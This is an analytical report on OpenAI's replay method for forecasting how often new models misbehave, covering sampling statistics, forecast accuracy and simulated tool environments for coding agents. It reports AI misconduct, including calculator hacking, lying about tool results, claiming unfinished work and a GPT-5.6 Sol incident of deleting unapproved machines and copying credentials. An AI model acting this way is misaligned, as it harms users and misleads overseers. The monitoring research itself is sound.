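All these figures assume independent samples, but employees' sessions are not independent because the same engineers return to the same repositories with the same tools. A broken build script that leads the candidate to bypass a check may cause that failure in hundreds of sessions, and a sample with no work on that script will miss all of them. A thousand sessions from one project therefore give a reviewer less information than a thousand from different projects.

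Survey statisticians make a rough correction for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of sessions in a group and ρ measures how alike sessions in the same group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 120,000 sessions came from 1,000 employees, with 120 sessions each, and ρ was 0.05. (Both the number of employees and ρ are invented.) The sample would then be equivalent to about 17,000 independent sessions, and a replay with no failures would rule out only rates above about 17 per 100,000, seven times the earlier limit. A developer could calculate the real correction from its own records and should publish it with the sample size.

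False alarms are a separate difficulty, and at low rates they can swamp the real cases. Pinterest has the same problem when it estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the relation

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

where θ is the true rate, r is the share of real violations that the grader catches, and f is the share of innocent items that it wrongly flags. If θ and f are both 0.1%, about half of the flagged items are false alarms. For a coding agent that misbehaves once in 100,000 responses, a grader that wrongly flags one innocent response in 10,000 would raise about ten false alarms for every real case.

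Freezing the grader can even hide the error. If it raises the same false alarms before and after the rollout, the forecast will closely match the realised rate, though both consist mostly of mistakes. When there are only a few flags, people can find the false alarms by reading every flagged response. Finding the cases the grader missed is much harder, because they are among more than 100,000 responses that nobody has read.

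### Sampling more heavily where failures are likely

Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling as a future remedy for rare failures. The developer divides its traffic into groups, or strata, takes extra samples from those where misbehaviour is more likely, and then corrects for having done so:

estimated rate = W₁K₁/n₁ + W₂K₂/n₂ + …

Each W is a group's share of real traffic, n is the number of responses replayed from that group, and K is the number of those responses that show the misbehaviour. Weighting by W keeps a heavily sampled group from inflating the overall rate.

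Suppose 1% of employees' sessions involve credentials, and the candidate misuses them in one out of every 5,000 responses in those sessions and never elsewhere. The overall rate is two in a million. A uniform sample of 120,000 responses contains about 1,200 from credential sessions and has only a 21% chance of including a misuse. If the developer instead takes 60,000 responses from credential sessions and 60,000 from the rest, it can expect to find 12 misuses. Multiplying 12/60,000 by 1% recovers the true rate of two in a million.

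Stratifying leaves the developer with only 60,000 responses from the other 99% of its traffic. If it finds no failures there, it can rule out only rates above about 5 per 100,000 in that traffic, whereas the uniform sample would have ruled out anything above 2.5. Stratifying therefore makes failures much easier to find if the developer has guessed correctly where they are most likely, but harder to find if it hasn't.

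Pinterest's system offers some evidence that this kind of sampling works in practice. It has run daily for over a year, and is more likely to select content that has more views or a higher risk score from another model, though every item in the pool has some chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues warn against skewing the sample too far, because a few items with very large weights can then dominate the estimate. But Pinterest scores content that already exists, while an AI developer would have to predict which prefixes will cause trouble for a model that has not yet responded to them. The old model's failures are the obvious guide, but they are least useful for finding failures that the old model did not have.

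OpenAI's LASER tool could help select the sessions to replay. OpenAI describes it as a way to combine simple classifiers with reasoning models to find high-value data for safety evaluation. Selecting promising sessions is enough to find failures, but to estimate their rate, a developer also has to know how likely each session was to enter the sample.

Stratifying still doesn't help much with a failure that is rare in the responses to any single prefix. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests in its most likely response, but with 74% of them at least once when they sampled 10,000 responses to each. A replay that takes one response per prefix can still estimate the overall rate without bias, but it gives little information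 about which sessions could go wrong.

Their remedy is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version that misbehaves more often, sample from that version, and multiply each result by

(probability of the response under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

On the researchers' benchmarks, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. A developer has the access to its own model that the method requires. Long coding sessions may be harder because the ratio is a product over every token the model writes, so over thousands of tokens it can vary enormously between responses. The researchers reduce this problem by using the unsafe version only for the start of a response, then switching back to the original model.

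Other researchers give up realistic prompts so they can study rarer events. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, criticise Deployment Simulation for losing resolution when events are rare enough. Their method moves towards a severe failure in stages, estimates the probability of each stage given the one before, and multiplies the results. It needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of extremely long outputs. But its prompts are artificial, generated from the vocabulary of another language model, and the researchers say the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A developer could use the method to compare two models under the same conditions, but not to forecast the number of incidents among its engineers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*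 (2026) describes the whole field as being at an early stage.

None of these sampling methods can test a situation that is missing from the old sessions. If a developer gives the candidate its first credentials for the training cluster on the day of the rollout, no earlier session will contain a message that prompts the model to use them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that neither stratified sampling nor the correction for it would be enough here. The developer would have to write those test cases itself, or withhold the credentials until it had recorded some sessions under supervision.

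## How well replay forecasts matched later use

OpenAI's main test of replay used ChatGPT conversations and compared each forecast with the new model's later behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the latest model in the test, the forecast was within a factor of two of the actual rate for 15 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as its predecessor would have come within a factor of two for 13 of them. Replay did better than this assumption on the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed a lot, but its worst error was much larger than any the assumption would have produced.

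### What OpenAI compared

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer.

| Model | Period sampled | Conversations | Role in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 | Starting point |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 | Forecast in hindsight |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 | Forecast in hindsight |
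| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 | Forecast fixed before the team saw the outcome |

The hindsight forecasts are weaker evidence because the researchers already knew the realised rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when they built the forecasting method. They may have tuned the method to those rates without meaning to.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment, extremism and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine mostly cover misalignment. They include inventing tool results, claiming to have finished work the model hasn't done, and presenting something as fact when the chain of thought indicates it isn't.

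A forecast is only useful if it beats what the developer could have guessed more cheaply, so the researchers compared replay with two alternatives. One was to reuse the previous model's realised rates. The other used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that OpenAI selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. These cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. OpenAI already used them for launch decisions, but a failure rate on difficult prompts has to be converted into a rate for ordinary use. For each category, the researchers did this by fitting the line

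log(realised rate) = α × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and then using it to estimate GPT-5.4's rate. Each line has two parameters and only three data points, so this was not a very demanding rival.

### The three versions of the GPT-5.4 forecast

The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecast on 6 March 2026, on a public site that dates such predictions. This seems to have been a day after the model's release. Williams and colleagues say the forecast came before the release, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was rolling out the model on 5 March. The team's schedule also implies that date, because measurement was to begin seven days after deployment and the sample begins on 12 March. The late registration matters little for the test, because the period the team was forecasting had not begun.

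On 20 April, after the measurement period had ended, the team replaced the forecasts with new ones from a more realistic replay. It kept the same categories, measurement period, hypotheses and statistical tests. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the new forecasts were made blind. Readers have to take the team's word for this, because the data already existed inside the company. OpenAI also did not have the new forecasts when it decided to release GPT-5.4.

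After inspecting the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes that had made replay look better than it was. An error in their code had weakened the estimates from difficult prompts, and they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7. They corrected both and published the results for all three versions. In this table, p is the probability of a result at least this favourable to replay if replay were no better than the alternative.

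| Version | Better than previous rates | p | Better than difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Replay never predicted clearly better than the previous model's rates, even with the transcription error in its favor. The faulty code contributed to the apparently strong April result against difficult prompts. The corrected p-value is 0.047, just below the usual 0.05 threshold, but Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory because they changed the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

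### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

The best-known result is that replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, counting only disallowed-content categories whose realised rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of the 13. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reported these figures as 92% and 54% but did not mention the failed test against the previous model's rates.

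Over all 27 comparable cases, replay was right 20 times and difficult prompts 16, a narrower gap than for the large changes alone. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight times and difficult prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance. Getting small changes wrong does little harm. But before a rollout, an assessor doesn't know which changes will be large, so can't know whether a particular forecast belongs to the group in which replay was right 92% of the time.

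Extremism accounts for much of the gap between replay and the difficult prompts on large changes. No model in the study failed any of the difficult extremism prompts, so those prompts could not predict a change, and each of the three tied scores counted as a miss. This is a real weakness in the prompts, but without extremism, replay would score 9 of 10 and the prompts 7 of 10.

In a forum summary, Williams and colleagues attribute the 92% figure to their GPT-5.4 study, but it covers 13 changes from three releases, and they made the forecasts for two of those releases in hindsight. For GPT-5.4 alone, replay forecasts were right about all four large changes, while forecasts from difficult prompts were right about two. Across all nine categories, each method was right about seven. When the researchers included the misalignment categories, which have no difficult prompts for comparison, replay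 predicted the direction of 84% of large changes across the three releases.

### How close were the forecast rates?

OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5×. If a misbehaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

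The correlation is less informative than it looks because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as the forecast. The median error is about 1.5× with either method. For a typical category, then, OpenAI learned little from the replay that it could not have learned from its existing records.

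For its formal tests, the team used a different score, the negative log-likelihood. If a forecast gives a probability p and the misbehaviour occurs in K of N responses, its score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. A forecast gets a higher score when it gave the actual count a low probability, and being off by the same factor usually raises the score more in common categories than in rare ones. This weighting makes sense if every case does equal harm, but the rare categories may include the most serious harms.

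A few categories largely determined the result against the previous model's rates:

| Rate per 100,000 responses | Previous model | Forecast | Realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

Replay predicted the rate of lying about tools almost exactly, while a developer relying on the old rate would have expected only about a third of the cases that occurred. Replay's errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed that gain. Without the fabricated facts category, the average score would have favoured replay. With so few categories deciding the outcome, the test could easily miss a modest advantage, so p = 0.66 doesn't show that replay is no better than the old rates.

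Replay's advantage over difficult prompts is equally fragile. The researchers calculated the difference between the two methods' scores in each of the nine categories, then reversed the signs of these differences in all 512 (2⁹) possible combinations. The p-value of 0.047 means that 24 of the 512 combinations favoured replay at least as strongly as the actual result. Almost all of replay's advantage came from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. GPT-5.4 had passed every difficult prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. A better way of converting the prompt results into a forecast might have avoided that error.

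Replay was most useful where behaviour changed. It predicted the later rate better than the previous rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a fixed bias in their replay, which matters most when a rate stays about the same.

### What OpenAI had on the day of release

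OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March and published with the model, includes an early set of replay forecasts for the 11 disallowed-content categories. These forecasts can be used to check what the method could offer when the company had to decide.

The earlier forecasts had a median error of about 1.9× against the realised rates in the June paper, compared with about 1.55× for the April forecasts in the same categories. The earlier forecasts were that GPT-5.4 would produce less disallowed content than GPT-5.2 in eight categories, but the realised rate rose in six of them. For emotional reliance, where a model encourages unhealthy dependence on itself, the forecast was 9.6 per 100,000 and the realised rate was 32.1, about two and a half times GPT-5.2's rate. OpenAI's separate tests with simulated users did not show this increase either. GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% for emotional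 reliance, better than GPT-5.2's 95.3%.

Rates in real use were higher than the March forecasts in 10 of the 11 categories. OpenAI had expected them to be lower, because the forecasts left out its other safeguards. The comparison is rough, since some of the card's GPT-5.2 rates differ considerably from those in the paper.

OpenAI used the forecasts mainly to check for serious deterioration and concluded that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in misbehaviour. Whether that was right depends on what counts as very significant. Most of the disallowed content remained rare, but the table would have misled a reviewer who read it as evidence that GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2.

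### The largest miss

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model passes off arithmetic as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In a sample of 700,000 responses, those rates correspond to about 12 and about 246 cases, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The forecast was also wrong about the direction of change. GPT-5.2's realised rate was 11.0, so OpenAI would have expected the behaviour almost to disappear, but it more than tripled. Anyone trying to train the behaviour out of the model might have taken the forecast as proof of success. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on their current procedure.

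Calculator hacking also provides the study's best evidence that an audit of replayed responses can find a new kind of misalignment. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, they found that the audit would have caught it before release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

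An audit only has to find a behaviour, while a forecast has to reproduce the conditions that determine how often it happens. Calculator hacking was common in GPT-5.1, so an audit could find it even if the replay got the rate somewhat wrong. But a replay that produces a behaviour too rarely also makes it harder to find. The team assumes an audit needs ten cases. At GPT-5.4's actual rate, about 28,000 responses would be expected to contain that many, but at the replayed rate, it would take nearly 600,000. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the audit might have missed it.

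It is also easier to show in hindsight that an audit would have found a behaviour than to find it when nobody knows it is there. The team's audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misalignment, so there was nothing new for replay to find in that release.

### Separating the environment from the conversations

A replay can go wrong because its software and tools differ from those in real use, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. To separate the two, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. In the notation introduced earlier, the ratio of the forecast to the realised rate is

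r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket measures the effect of prefix shift by changing the conversations while keeping the model and environment the same. The second measures environment error by comparing replay with real use on the same conversations. These two errors can cancel. Suppose the forecast is 20 per 100,000, GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations gives 10, and the realised rate is 20. The forecast matches the realised rate only because two 2× errors went in opposite directions.

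For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the environment had matched real use exactly, the second bracket would equal one and only prefix shift would remain. The largest error from prefix shift was about 2.5×, so the researchers expect a faithful environment to reduce their worst error from 21× to around that level. They suspect the environment errors came mainly from a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software that serves ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed it. They do not report rerunning the GPT-5.4 forecast with the corrected software, so the drop to around 2.5× is a projection.

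It may also be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that changing the conversations has the same effect in a faulty environment as in a faithful one. If the replay made GPT-5.4 less likely to use its browser, calculator hacking would be rare whichever conversations the researchers gave it, so prefix shift would look small for that behaviour.

OpenAI gives a good reason to take the largest errors seriously even though the average is decent. If a developer knows that its replay occasionally goes badly wrong, it can't tell whether a large forecast increase is a real warning or a fault in the simulation. It would have to investigate each one, and nothing similar would prompt it to investigate a forecast that was falsely reassuring. Replaying the current model on its own conversations helps because it shows, before the rollout, which categories the simulation gets wrong.

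The same check could also correct the forecasts. A developer could replay the same conversations with the old and new models, then multiply the old model's realised rate by the ratio of the new replayed rate to the old one. Any bias that affects both replays equally would cancel out. Williams and colleagues compare replayed rates this way to predict whether a rate will rise or fall, but not to forecast the rate itself. Their published figures allow a rough test for the nine disallowed-content categories that difficult prompts also cover. The median error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 1.25×, compared with 1.5× for the replay forecast and 1.4× for the unchanged old rate. This test covers only nine categories and was done after the event, so it can't establish that the correction works, but a developer could try it with little extra work.

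Forecasts also depend on when the replayed conversations took place. The researchers sampled GPT-5.2's traffic over a long period, partly to avoid depending on one season's habits. They later found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. This suggests that the most recent conversations would give better forecasts, although some of the variation could be due to changes OpenAI made to its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) during these periods. Because rates vary from week to week, a model has no single actual rate to forecast. GPT-5.4's rates, for example, come from two weeks in March and might have been different in May.

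### Forecasts from public conversations

The team also tested how much less accurate the forecasts would be without OpenAI's private data. The team took 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by people who agreed to publication in exchange for free access. It then had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response.

The average multiplicative error was 2.44× for forecasts based on WildChat, compared with 1.75× for those based on recent private conversations. These averages are higher than the 1.5× median because a few large errors pull them up. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but someone choosing the safer model this way would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

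Even these results are surprisingly good, given the conversations replayed. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and that about two thirds of those they sampled contain no more than two user messages. In 3%, the user only says hello. Yet when these old conversations were replayed, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use. A replay can therefore reveal a new model's peculiar habits even when the earlier conversation contains no sign of them.

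Forecasts based on WildChat were much worse for the behaviours most relevant to agents. Sheahan and Carroll identified six such categories, including lying about tools, fabricating facts and misrepresenting finished work. Multiplicative errors for these categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. This may be because WildChat's old, short chats rarely involve the long tasks and tools that lead to these failures.

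Outsiders would also usually lack the model's chain of thought. Across the three GPT-5-series models, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could have been due to chance. The effect was much larger for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs evidence that the model was unsure in order to detect the concealment.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They collected responses from 15 models, made by four developers, to 10,000 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. For those models, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The researchers suggest that both methods may mostly be measuring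 ordinary faults such as made-up facts and poor handling of instructions. If so, the agreement provides little evidence about dangerous misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 was also judging models from its own developer, OpenAI, against their competitors. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### What carries over to use inside the company

The forecasting study left out all traffic from Codex and the API (through which other companies build on OpenAI's models), as well as the employee and Enterprise conversations already mentioned. It therefore tested replay on people who differ from OpenAI's internal users and mostly do different work. A median error of 1.5× among ChatGPT users is no particular reason to expect the same error among OpenAI's engineers.

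The categories that matter also differ. A developer about to give its staff a new coding agent has little need for a forecast of sexual content, but it would care about most of the nine other categories. For GPT-5.4, replay's forecasts were more accurate than the previous rate in only four of those nine, though some of the gains were large, including the one for lying about tools. None of the 20 categories covers using a colleague's credentials, deleting files or getting around an access restriction, which are among the failures a company would most want to predict before giving an agent access to its systems.

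The error decomposition probably applies to internal use better than the error rates do. A mismatch in the environment could produce a 21× error for a chatbot with a browser, and the problem is likely to be harder for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls against files and services that keep changing. Prefix shift could also be worse, because the GPT-5 models followed one another every few months and people used them in similar ways, whereas an internal rollout may come with new tools and permissions. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that replay works when a model's capabilities change suddenly.

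Before relying on a forecast for a new agent, a developer can at least replay its current agent on staff sessions to see where the environment fails. It can also publish how each forecast turned out, including any that were off by a factor of 21.

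## Replaying employees' coding sessions before an internal rollout

OpenAI replayed about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, to preview how GPT-5.5 would behave in the same work (Williams et al.). When GPT-5.4 did the replay, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories, though nearly all of its misbehaviour was minor. Unlike the ChatGPT study, this experiment examined internal use directly. However, OpenAI has not published how often GPT-5.5 went on to misbehave in its staff's sessions, so the forecast has not been publicly checked.

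### Why the candidate can't use the real tools

Replaying a chatbot conversation often requires little more than its text. But to reproduce a coding session exactly, OpenAI would have to restore every system the agent could reach to its state at the time, including the cluster's job queue and the contents of shared folders. Williams and colleagues say this can be infeasible in practice.

Connecting the candidate to the live systems would make the replay realistic, but the candidate could then cause the real harm that OpenAI wants to forecast, such as leaking data, damaging something or borrowing a colleague's token. The risk grows with the size of the replay. A model that does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 sessions would be expected to do it 12 times in a replay of 120,000.

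Grading only the candidate model's first tool call, without running it, would be safe but would probably catch little misbehavior. An agent can make hundreds of calls and often misbehaves only after one of them fails.

OpenAI instead had a second language model, the tool simulator, supply the results of tool calls. Ruan, Dong and colleagues had already used this idea in ToolEmu, a sandbox they described in 2024. In it, a language model simulates tools so that testers can look for an agent's dangerous mistakes without building each tool. ToolEmu's results only had to be plausible, because the scenarios were invented. A forecast of how often something happens also needs simulated results to occur at realistic rates. If the simulator reports broken tools twice as often as real systems break, an agent that cuts corners when tools break will look worse than it is.

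### What the simulator has to work with

OpenAI gave the simulator four aids, and each improved the realism of the replay when used alone.

The original trajectory shows the simulator what GPT-5.4 did in the same session and what results it got. If the candidate makes an identical call, the simulator can return the recorded result. If the call is only similar, such as reading the last 200 lines of a log where GPT-5.4 read the last 100, the simulator fills in something plausible. The record also preserves temporary faults, such as a service that was down for a minute. Williams and colleagues think these faults may be important because unexpected tool failures often lead a model to misbehave. A simulator without the record might make every tool work, leaving the candidate with no obstacles to get around. But recorded results can go out of date during the replay. If the candidate renames a file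 and then lists the folder, the simulator has to recognize that the recorded listing is now wrong.

The simulator also has a copy of the repository as it stood at the time of the conversation, including files that the engineer had not yet added to version control. OpenAI puts this copy in a container, an isolated software environment. When the candidate issues a command that needs nothing outside the repository, such as a set of tests, the simulator can run it there and return the actual output, so it does not have to make up results for much of ordinary programming. The container does not help with commands that depend on the training cluster, a shared drive or another person's machine.

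A database of tool calls and results from other conversations shows the simulator what a tool's responses usually look like. This should prevent obvious mistakes, such as an error message in the wrong format. It helps much less with the content of the responses, since another engineer's session can't show whether last night's evaluation job is still running. If staff get a new tool along with the new model, the database will have no examples of it.

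Finally, read-only access to network services lets the simulator look up what a request would probably have returned, such as a page of documentation or a colleague's message, without giving the candidate a way to change anything. But unless a service keeps its history, it returns current information, so a fault that was open during the original session may now appear as fixed. And if the candidate posts a message or cancels a job, the simulator can't carry out the request, so it has to invent a confirmation and keep every later result consistent with it.

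### When the new model takes a different path

In the earlier example, an engineer's job failed because of an expired token, and GPT-5.4 asked the engineer to renew it. In the replay, the candidate first rereads the logs, and the simulator returns the recorded text. Next, the candidate searches the repository for another way to log in, and the container can run this search. Then the candidate opens a shared folder that GPT-5.4 never accessed.

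The original trajectory is of little use once the candidate looks in a folder that the original session didn't open. If the simulator has read-only access to that folder, it can report the real contents. Otherwise it has to invent them, and the result may depend on whether it includes a colleague's token. The candidate may use an invented token, which the grader will count as a violation, but that violation can't happen if the simulator invents an empty folder. If the candidate does find a token, the simulator also has to invent whether the service accepts it. A refusal might make the candidate give up or try something worse.

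The most serious difficulty with the method is that the simulator tends to have the least information at the points that matter most for the forecast, because new misbehaviour usually involves doing something the old model didn't do. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original trajectory helps less when the new model departs substantially from it, but they don't measure how much realism falls as the two diverge. A developer could measure this by grouping the replays according to how many of the candidate's calls also appear in the original session and reporting results for each group.

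Real incidents give some idea of how much depends on systems outside the repository. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a later family of models, describes cases that its monitor flagged while staff were using GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, a user authorised the model to delete three remote virtual machines. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work may have been lost. In another, a remote job couldn't read its files in the cloud, so the model searched hidden stores of credentials on the local machine, copied access tokens to the remote machine and restarted the job.

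A copy of the repository would not contain the virtual machines or the credentials. A replay could reproduce the first incident only if the simulator reported that the three named machines were missing and that others were available. If the simulator instead treated the names as correct, the model could delete the machines the user named, and the replay would show no problem.

### Could a judge tell a replay from the real session?

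To measure realism, Williams and colleagues gave a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared prefix and two continuations in random order. One was the real continuation by GPT-5.4, and the other was by GPT-5.5 with simulated tools. The judge had to pick the real one. Without the four aids, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time.

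A judge that can't tell the real and simulated continuations apart has to guess, and will pick the simulated one as real half the time. So the best score for a simulator is 50%. A score of 70% would be no better, because the judge would be detecting a difference but misjudging which continuation was real.

The scores are easier to interpret with a simple model. Suppose the judge recognises a share q of the simulated continuations with certainty and guesses the rest. The share it mistakes for real is then

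w = (1 − q) / 2

and so q = 1 − 2w. This can be applied to OpenAI's other published results too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, reports an earlier version of the test in which the real continuation won 52.5% of the time. The GPT-5.6 card reports a later one with a newer judge. In the table, the last column is calculated with the formula.

| Candidate and source | Simulator's aids | Judge | Simulated taken for real | Share recognised (q) |
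|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, June paper | None | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5, system card | Original trajectory and code | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5, June paper | All four | GPT-5.4 | 49.5% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, system card | All four | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 16% |

The original trajectory and the code seem to account for most of the improvement from 11.6%, though the system card's test and the paper's may have differed in other ways. The large improvement is good evidence that a simulator with access to the facts works better than one that generates everything from scratch.

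A judge that can tell the real and simulated continuations apart proves that they differ, but a judge's failure to do so is weaker evidence that the finished simulation is faithful, because the judge may have missed a difference. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have accepted details it had invented because they were what it would have predicted. OpenAI tried to improve the judge. Over eight rounds, AI agents alternated between rewriting the simulator's instructions to fool the judge and rewriting the judge's instructions to catch the simulator. This is a more demanding test than one with a fixed judge, but the judge is still limited by GPT-5.4's abilities.

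The result for GPT-5.6 Sol supports this concern. With all four aids, Sol, a newer judge, picked the real continuation 58% of the time. Sol may have been better at spotting simulated results, or its own sessions may have been harder to simulate because it strayed further from the recorded path. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by having Sol judge the old GPT-5.5 replays.

The continuations also came from different models as well as different tools, so a judge might recognise GPT-5.5's coding style without finding anything wrong with the tool results. Replaying GPT-5.4 and comparing the result with its own original continuation would test the tools alone.

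An average over all sessions also barely reflects the sessions that matter most. If one continuation in 10,000 involves serious misbehaviour, and the judge recognises all of these as simulated, the overall score falls only from 50% to 49.995%. The simulator could reach parity by reproducing test results well, even if it were very bad at reproducing a cloud account full of credentials. A separate realism test on the flagged continuations would be much more informative, and it would need few enough comparisons for people to judge them.

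### What the replay forecast for GPT-5.5

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, OpenAI reports, its rates of misalignment matched those in real traffic "just about, within error bars".

This is encouraging, given that the same kind of check on ChatGPT traffic had found very large errors. But the error bars are wide for rare behaviour, which limits how encouraging the result is.

This was also the easiest test for the simulator, because GPT-5.4 is more likely than any other model to repeat its own recorded steps, so the simulator can often return a recorded result. GPT-5.5 will depart from the record more often. The check therefore shows that the simulation works reasonably well when the model stays close to the original path, but not how well it works when the model departs from that path.

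For the forecast in the GPT-5.5 card, a monitor classified each final response by category and rated its severity from 0 to 4. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories. (Its June post about the replay of the 120,000 GPT-5.4 sessions reports this for most categories.) Nearly all the misalignment was low severity. The rate at severity 3 was 0.01% for both models, no response reached severity 4, and the replay found no new kind of severe misalignment.

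OpenAI then grouped the flagged responses by what the user was doing and what the model did wrong. After people had reviewed the groups, they covered 86.4% of the flags. Some of the behaviours that had become significantly more common were:

- treating work that was already there as the model's own
- ignoring the user's limits on what kind of code changes it could make
- taking action when the user had only asked a question.

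These three findings are more useful to a developer than an overall rate. An engineer who knows that GPT-5.5 may start editing files in response to a question can tell it not to, or run it without write access. All three also fit a model that is too eager to get on with the job, which is how OpenAI later described GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both models have a published rate of 0.01% at severity 3, but their unrounded rates could differ by a factor of nearly three. A rate published as 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015% before rounding, or about 6 to 18 cases in a sample of 120,000.

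OpenAI had each model respond to the same prefixes. The company describes the results as relative propensities because any fault in the simulation that affects both models equally should cancel out. But in replays of sessions that GPT-5.4 originally carried out, the simulator gives GPT-5.5 more invented results and fewer recorded ones than it gives GPT-5.4. If invented results make a model more likely to misbehave, for example because they contradict each other and confuse it, the replay will make GPT-5.5 look worse than it is. If the invented tools work too smoothly, GPT-5.5 will look better than it is.

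The prefixes in the system card's test complicate this further, because some came from GPT-5.4 sessions and others from sessions with a pre-final version of GPT-5.5. In the second group, GPT-5.5 had the advantage of continuing work similar to its own. OpenAI published only the combined results. Separate results for each group would show whether GPT-5.5 looks worse mainly when it has to depart from another model's approach.

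### What OpenAI did with the forecast

The same mixture of prefixes shows that some staff were already using a version of GPT-5.5 when OpenAI ran the replay in the system card, so OpenAI could not have used that replay to decide whether to give them access. OpenAI presented it as a trial of a method that would help before future large-scale internal deployments. It called the results an additional signal about internal risk and concluded that they were further evidence of a low propensity for severe misalignment in internal use.

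This reading of the numbers seems fair, provided the monitor recognises severe misalignment. But OpenAI has not described any change it made to GPT-5.5's internal rollout because of the forecast, such as tighter permissions or closer review. Its June post says that insights from Deployment Simulation have informed mitigations and deployment decisions, but gives no example from internal use.

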